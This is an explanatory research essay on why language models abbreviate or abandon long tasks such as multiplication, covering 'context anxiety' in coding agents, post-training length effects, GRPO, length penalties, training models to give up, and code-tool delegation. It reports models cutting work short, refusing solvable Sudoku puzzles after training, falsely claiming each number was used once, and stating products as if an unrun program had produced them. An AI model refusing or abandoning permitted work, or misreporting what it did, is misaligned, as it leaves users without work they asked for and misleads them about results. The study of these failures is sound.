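The most suggestive recent reports of reluctance come from companies that use models for long programming jobs. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes adapting the company's coding agent, Devin, to a new Anthropic model. The model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished as it neared what it treated as the end of its context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, including its own output. It did this even when it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". Fortune (2025) repeated the finding but added no independent evidence.

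Reminders at the start of the prompt were not enough to stop the hurrying, so Cognition put them at the end as well. The company then turned on a context window of a million tokens but limited use to 200,000. The model behaved as though it had plenty of room, and it stopped taking shortcuts.

This is the closest thing to a test of the "larger output limit" row in the table. Dalton's multiplication test gave a similar hint, since a higher limit changed the results even though the model didn't use the extra tokens. A model that was generally reluctant to do long work should have stopped early anyway. Sonnet 4.5 seems instead to have been saving tokens because it misjudged how many it had left. Cognition noticed that it consistently underestimated the number and stated its wrong figures very precisely.

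The behaviour therefore looks like a faulty judgement about token use. Imitation could still play a part, because people rush and summarise when they run out of time or space, and a model near its token limit may do the same. But human writers have no token limits, and Cognition suspected that training had made the model aware of how many tokens its actions would produce.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own long programming jobs. With Sonnet 4.5, summarising the earlier conversation to free up space didn't fix it, and engineers had to start a fresh session with notes from the old one. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the problem disappeared when they ran the same system with Claude Opus 4.5. Both models presumably learned from a lot of human text, so a difference in later training is a more likely cause than a human habit of hurrying. The two models may also differ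 in size and in other ways that could matter.

These are engineers' observations, without published counts or controlled comparisons, and programming jobs differ from multiplication in many ways. An experiment could separate the effect of the stated limit from that of the real one by telling a model it has 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 tokens for a 20-digit multiplication while always allowing 100,000. If the model showed more working when told it had more tokens, it would be adjusting to the space it expected to have. If it wrote the same two rows each time, habit would be a more likely explanation.

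### Tests of task preferences

Developers have also begun to test which tasks their models prefer. Anthropic included a welfare assessment in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The assessment draws on the model's behaviour, its statements about itself and apparent signs of emotion. According to *Section 5*, a summary of that part of the card, it also draws on evaluations of task preferences.

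When a model says it prefers interesting work to long multiplication, it may be imitating human text, just as it may be when it writes "tedious" in a transcript. The stated preference is evidence of reluctance only if it predicts what the model does when it has no choice of task.

A more useful test would separate length from repetition. Researchers could offer a choice between a multiplication that takes 4,000 tokens and an essay of the same length, then make the essay two or three times as long. A model that avoids long work should switch to the multiplication as the essay gets longer. If it keeps choosing the essay, it is avoiding repetition or copying people who do.

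The researchers could then repeat the choice with each model playing different roles, such as a novelist and a bookkeeper who takes pride in careful sums. Based on human text, we would expect these characters to choose differently. If a model's choices changed with the role, imitation would be the simpler explanation. The case for a goal-like reluctance would be much stronger if models avoided the longer task in every role, and if those that did so most consistently also skipped the most rows when they had to multiply.

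## How post-training shifts the habit

Each stage of post-training can lengthen or shorten what a model writes, so a chatbot may skip steps because of its pretraining, its post-training or both.

### Example answers

A model trained on example answers learns their length as well as their content. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024; not the Bai and colleagues who trained small networks to multiply) showed this with long articles in *LongWriter*. They asked eight chat models for articles of 1,000 to 30,000 words on subjects such as the history of the Roman Empire. None could write much more than 2,000 words, although no reply reached the model's output limit. When asked for more than 10,000 words, the models gave shorter replies on average because they refused more often.

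To find the cause, the researchers took one base model, GLM-4-9B, and a set of 180,000 example conversations. They trained it three times, each time removing answers above a certain length:

| Longest answer allowed in training | Examples kept | Longest output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

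The last step added only about 3,400 examples and doubled the longest output. All three models had the same pretraining, which included much longer texts, so pretraining can't explain the difference.

The researchers then added 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words, which GPT-4o had planned and written one paragraph at a time. The resulting models could write 10,000 to 20,000 words. On requests for 4,000 words or more, the examples raised GLM-4-9B's length score from 0 to 80 out of 100. It had scored 0 without them because every reply was less than a third of the requested length. Its replies to other requests did not become longer.

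Training on long human texts did not have this effect. The researchers took 6,000 of them from pretraining data, had a model write a request for each, and trained on the pairs. The score on the longest requests was zero again. The researchers attributed this to messy web pages and to requests unlike those of real users. A model can evidently be trained on a great deal of long text without learning to answer users' requests at length. Worked multiplications in a pretraining corpus might fail to shape a chatbot's replies for the same reason.

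These results show a model imitating its post-training examples, which is evidence against any explanation that traces a chatbot's short replies directly to what is rare in human text. But they come from 2024 and concern prose, and reasoning models now write far more than 2,000 words. At the time, a ceiling of 2,000 words (about 2,700 tokens) would have allowed about 270 digit products at ten tokens each, enough to multiply two 16-digit numbers but not two 20-digit ones. That ceiling can't explain why GPT-4o wrote about 300 words when Ma and Liu asked for 1,000.

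Developers can also discourage long answers by accident. If they average the loss within each example before averaging across examples, a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. *LongWriter* found that this weakened performance on long outputs and gave every token equal weight instead.

### Human preferences

The next stage, training on preferences, at first pushed models towards longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that much of the apparent improvement from this training came from extra length. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement.

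Language models that judge other models' answers had a similar bias toward longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) reported that one version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose. They corrected for this by estimating which answer the judge would have preferred if both were the same length. Developers can also correct for length in training by subtracting a small amount from the reward for each extra token.

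The preference for long answers and the length penalty meant to correct it both have little to do with whether a model writes out its working. A rater who compares a clear explanation of long multiplication with a page of 400 single-digit products may well prefer the explanation, especially if the rater doesn't check the total. A preference for long answers would then lead the model to write more explanation but no more of the products. A penalty based only on token count would penalize the 400 products as if they were padding, even if the user had asked for them.

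Preference training can also favour replies of the length the user requested. Bai and colleagues generated four replies to each of about 4,000 long writing requests and scored them for quality and for closeness to the requested length. They trained the *LongWriter* model to favour the best reply over one of the others, alongside some 50,000 ordinary preference pairs. Its length score on the longest requests rose from 80 to 90. Developers could similarly score multiplications by checking whether a reply contains every row.

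### Rewards for correct results

DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes an experiment, R1-Zero, in which the company trained a base model by reinforcement learning without first training it on example answers. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Neither reward depended on length, but the average reply grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, while accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

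The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), helps explain why. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the method compares each with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 4,738 × 2,956. In two, it writes out the working and gets the right answer, for a reward of 1. In the other six, it guesses wrong, for a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each guess has −0.58. Training makes everything in the two correct attempts more likely, including the opening words that led to the working. On a problem like 3 × 4, all eight attempts would be right with or without working, so none would have an advantage and training would not favor writing it out.

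The model also learns nothing from a problem it never gets right. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *D-CORE* that the advantage becomes negligible when all the rewards are nearly the same. If all eight attempts at a 20-digit multiplication fail, an attempt that gets 399 of the 400 digit products right receives no more reward than a guess. Rewards for correct results therefore encourage written working at lengths where the model sometimes succeeds. On longer problems, the model depends on whatever carries over from shorter ones.

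Some of the growth in length may come from the algorithm itself. The original form of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's length in tokens, so a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets one fortieth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and argued that it makes wrong answers longer. We therefore can't assume that all the extra text in a reasoning model's reply is there because it helped.

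### Habits already in the base model

Reinforcement learning can only reward steps that the model sometimes writes out, so the base model's habits should matter. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After the same training, Qwen got about 60% of the problems right and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen was already more likely to check its results and back out of dead ends.

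Llama caught up when the researchers first trained it on examples that contained these habits, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. Further pretraining on mathematical text rich in the habits had the same effect. Training on meaningless filler of the same length as the examples did not help.

This limits the role of imitation in the explanation. If a base model almost never writes out a full multiplication, reinforcement learning may have nothing to reinforce, and the rarity of such working in human text would still affect the finished chatbot. But training on a modest number of examples can teach a missing habit, so a developer who wanted full working could probably get it. The study also looked at different habits, checking and backtracking, which help with a search, whereas long multiplication mainly requires the model to keep going.

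In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning models mostly learn when to use abilities that the base model already has. They identified kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result, and for each one found a change to the base model's internal values that would bring it out. They then used a reasoning model to determine when to apply each change. This hybrid closed up to 91% of the performance gap between base and reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, without training the base model further and with changes applied at only 12% of the tokens.

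If the same is true of multiplication, skipping is a failure to start or continue a procedure that the model knows. But 91% was the best result among several combinations of models, and the problems didn't require hundreds of repeated steps. It is also easier to signal from outside when a model should check an equation than to supply the accuracy it needs at every step of a 20-digit multiplication.

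Xu and colleagues found that models that had already had reinforcement learning, such as Qwen3-8B, seldom broke a task into parts when it required several rounds of calls to outside programs. Qwen3-8B reflected at length instead. They call this "lazy reasoning", although the model wrote too much rather than too little. An existing reinforcement learning method had lowered the model's score on such tasks from 33.0% to 26.8%. Training on 40,000 demonstrations of breaking tasks down, followed by a different form of reinforcement learning, raised it to 63.8%. The model had written the reasoning in the demonstrations itself, guided by reference solutions, so it could already do much of the work when given the structure.

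### Penalties for length

Long reasoning is expensive, so developers have also begun to reward models for stopping sooner. The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI (2025) describes one such reward in *Kimi k1.5*. It compares the length of each attempt with the shortest and longest attempts at the same problem:

length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

A correct attempt receives this score on top of its usual reward, while a wrong one receives it only if it is negative. With invented lengths, and equal weight on correctness and length, four attempts at 4,738 × 2,956 might score as follows:

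| Attempt | Tokens | Reward for correctness | Length score applied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four rows and a correct total | 100 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| All 16 digit products and a correct total | 200 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| Rambling attempt with a wrong total | 400 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Correct working always scores higher than a wrong guess, so this reward would not teach a model to guess at problems it can reliably solve. But it favours writing four rows over writing 16 products, so a model could learn to abbreviate in this way even when a user had asked for every product.

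On very long problems, the penalty can make guessing the better choice. Suppose full working is the longest kind of attempt and has a probability p of being right. Its expected total is p − 0.5, compared with zero for a quick wrong guess, so it is the better choice only if p is above 50%. A model that gets 99.9% of digit products right would get 67% of 20-digit multiplications right, so it should write out the working. At 99.8%, it would get only 45% of the multiplications right, so it should guess.

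This training would make the model give up at about the length where its attempts usually fail, so its skipping would look like a sound judgement about whether the effort is worthwhile. But because training would have set that length, a model that later became more accurate might keep stopping there.

### Training models to give up

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained models to abandon problems they could not solve. They first gave five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b, Countdown problems with three to eight numbers. The models almost never gave up on their own, which fits the persistence Wang found on grid puzzles. Most of their failures were plausible solutions that contained an error. In one, the model used the number 6 twice, then wrote that it had used each number once.

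The researchers then trained two Qwen3 models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability p of success has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so refusing is again the better choice when p is below 50%. If a refusal earned 0.5, the threshold would be 75%, and a model with a 67% chance of getting a 20-digit multiplication right should refuse it.

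The reward alone did not teach the smaller model to refuse. With either reward value for refusals, it refused less than 1% of Countdown problems after training, presumably because it refused too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce refusing. The researchers therefore turned failed attempts into refusals by replacing the wrong answer with an apology and a statement that the model could not solve the problem, then having the model summarise its progress. They put each edited attempt back into the training with a reward of 0.

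They trained the models only on Countdown and tested them on Sudoku, which requires longer reasoning, to check whether training had made them give up too easily. In the table, "Correctness only" means a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

| Model and training | Countdown: correct | Countdown: refused | Sudoku: correct | Sudoku: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 59.7% | 13.9% | 46.9% | 10.6% |
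| Qwen3-8B, correctness only | 64.1% | 0.3% | 43.3% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to give up | 61.0% | 37.2% | 46.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 63.3% | 7.9% | 50.8% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, correctness only | 56.4% | 2.2% | 43.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained to give up | 67.3% | 32.5% | 44.9% | 38.9% |

When the models failed to solve a Countdown problem, the smaller one gave a wrong answer instead of refusing 7.0% of the time, down from 65.5%, and the larger one did so 1.0% of the time, down from 78.6%. (The table implies about 5% instead of 7.0%, and the paper's corresponding Sudoku figures fit its other results less well.) Rewarding only correctness instead nearly eliminated refusals on Countdown.

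It is harder to judge how much the training reduced accuracy on longer problems that the models could solve. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on Sudoku fell by 5.9 percentage points as its refusals doubled, so it may have refused some puzzles that it could have solved. But accuracy fell even further with the correctness reward, which didn't teach it to refuse. Training on a single game may therefore have caused much of the loss. Qwen3-8B lost only 0.6 points on Sudoku. On AIME 2024, it lost 0.8 points and used 16% fewer tokens.

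The researchers also trained both models on a fixed set of correct solutions and appropriate refusals, without reinforcement learning. This worked fairly well on Countdown but did much more damage than the previous method on Sudoku. The models had solved about half of the Sudoku puzzles before this training, but afterward they refused more than 90% and solved none. This is clear evidence that post-training can make a model refuse long work that it is able to do. The refusals can be explained without a human habit or an aversion to effort.

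The wording of a refusal can also come from post-training. One trained model, given eight numbers and a target of 151, gave up on a solvable problem and explained that more exploration without a systematic algorithm or a computational aid would be unproductive. The apology at the start of its explanation came almost word for word from text the researchers had inserted during training.

Countdown and Sudoku require search, and a model may be unable to tell whether it is close to a solution. A rule for giving up that works well on these puzzles could do harm if it carried over to long multiplication, where 200 finished partial products are progress toward the answer.

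### Post-training as the cause

A rival to the imitation explanation holds that post-training causes the skipping. In one version, training has never given reasoning models a reason to carry out many dull operations, and has instead rewarded clever ways around them. Good solutions to competition problems, for example, usually avoid long calculations.

If post-training merely failed to reward tedious work, it left the base model's habits alone, and we would still have to explain why the base model skips steps. Imitation of human text could be that explanation. If post-training rewarded workarounds, that could itself teach a model to skip steps, even if its base model would have written out every row.

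Zvi Mowshowitz's *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* quotes another version from the economist Kevin Bryan, responding to Apple's Tower of Hanoi results. Bryan says that if he had five minutes for a problem that takes an hour on paper, he would "probably give you an approximate solution or a heuristic". He believes that reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to do the same, and that public models try not to "overthink".

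R1-Zero's reward doesn't support this, because a close approximation to a product earns no more than a wild guess. Bryan's account requires time pressure, such as a length penalty or a token limit. The Kimi reward shows that such pressure exists, but Bryan gives no evidence about how developers trained the models in Apple's study. Even under that pressure, a model would learn to approximate only if approximations earned some credit.

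An informal trial that a user described online shows how hard it is to tell which explanation is right by testing a finished model. The user asked OpenAI's o3-mini to explain a multiplication algorithm and then apply it to two 13-digit numbers, which takes 169 digit products. The model wrote that carrying out all the steps would take a long time, and gave a wrong answer. When the user told it to follow the algorithm anyway, it did so and got the right answer. This counts against the explanations that the model lacked the ability or had correctly predicted that it would fail. But the model could have been either imitating human text or using shortcuts it had learned from its rewards.

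The accounts differ more clearly in what they predict for the base model and for the versions that developers save during training:

| Measurement | If the habit comes from human text | If post-training creates it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model that continues a lesson on long multiplication | Seldom writes full working for long numbers | Writes it at lengths where the finished chatbot skips |
| Versions saved during post-training | Skipping is present from the start, and falls where training rewards working | Skipping rises during a particular stage |
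| Chatbots with the same base model and different rewards | Similar skipping where neither reward bears on it | Skipping that depends on the rewards |
| Remarks that the work is tedious | Already likely continuations in the base model | Become much more common during training |

On short word problems, the evidence favours human text as the source of the habit, because the base models Wang and Zhou tested already tended to answer directly, and post-training seems to have weakened that tendency.

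For long articles, the evidence favours post-training as the explanation, because the same base model acquired different length limits from different examples. Neither result settles why models skip steps in long multiplication. A model may learn from its rewards to start the working and from a length penalty to abandon it, so researchers would need to record separately how often each saved version of the model starts writing the rows and how often it finishes them.

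### Handing the work to a program

Many chatbots can now write and run code, and having a code tool during reinforcement learning changes which attempts succeed. A one-line program multiplies two 20-digit numbers correctly in a few dozen tokens, while written working takes at least 4,000 tokens and can fail at any step. If the reward depends only on the result, the program earns more reward whenever the written attempt goes wrong. If there is also a length penalty, the program earns more even when both answers are right.

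In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to run code during its reasoning. It reached 67% on AIME 2024 after 400 training steps, while a version that reasoned only in text reached 40% after 1,080 steps. AIME's competition problems need more than arithmetic, but the result shows how strongly such training can favour code over calculation in words.

A model with this training may pass long calculations to a program by default. That meets the request if the user wants only the product, but not if the user is testing written arithmetic. A user who wants to see the rows can get them if the program prints each one and the model includes them in its reply. A pupil learning the method may also need an explanation of the carries, which the printed rows don't provide.

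Developers could discourage models from delegating a procedure to a code tool when the user wants the process written out. To do this, they could include training tasks in which the tool is unavailable and the reward depends on the rows themselves.

The habit can also persist when the model has no tool to run code. A model that usually writes a program and reads its output may still write the program, then state a product as though the program had run. That number has the same weaknesses as any other direct answer, but the code above it makes it look like the program's output.
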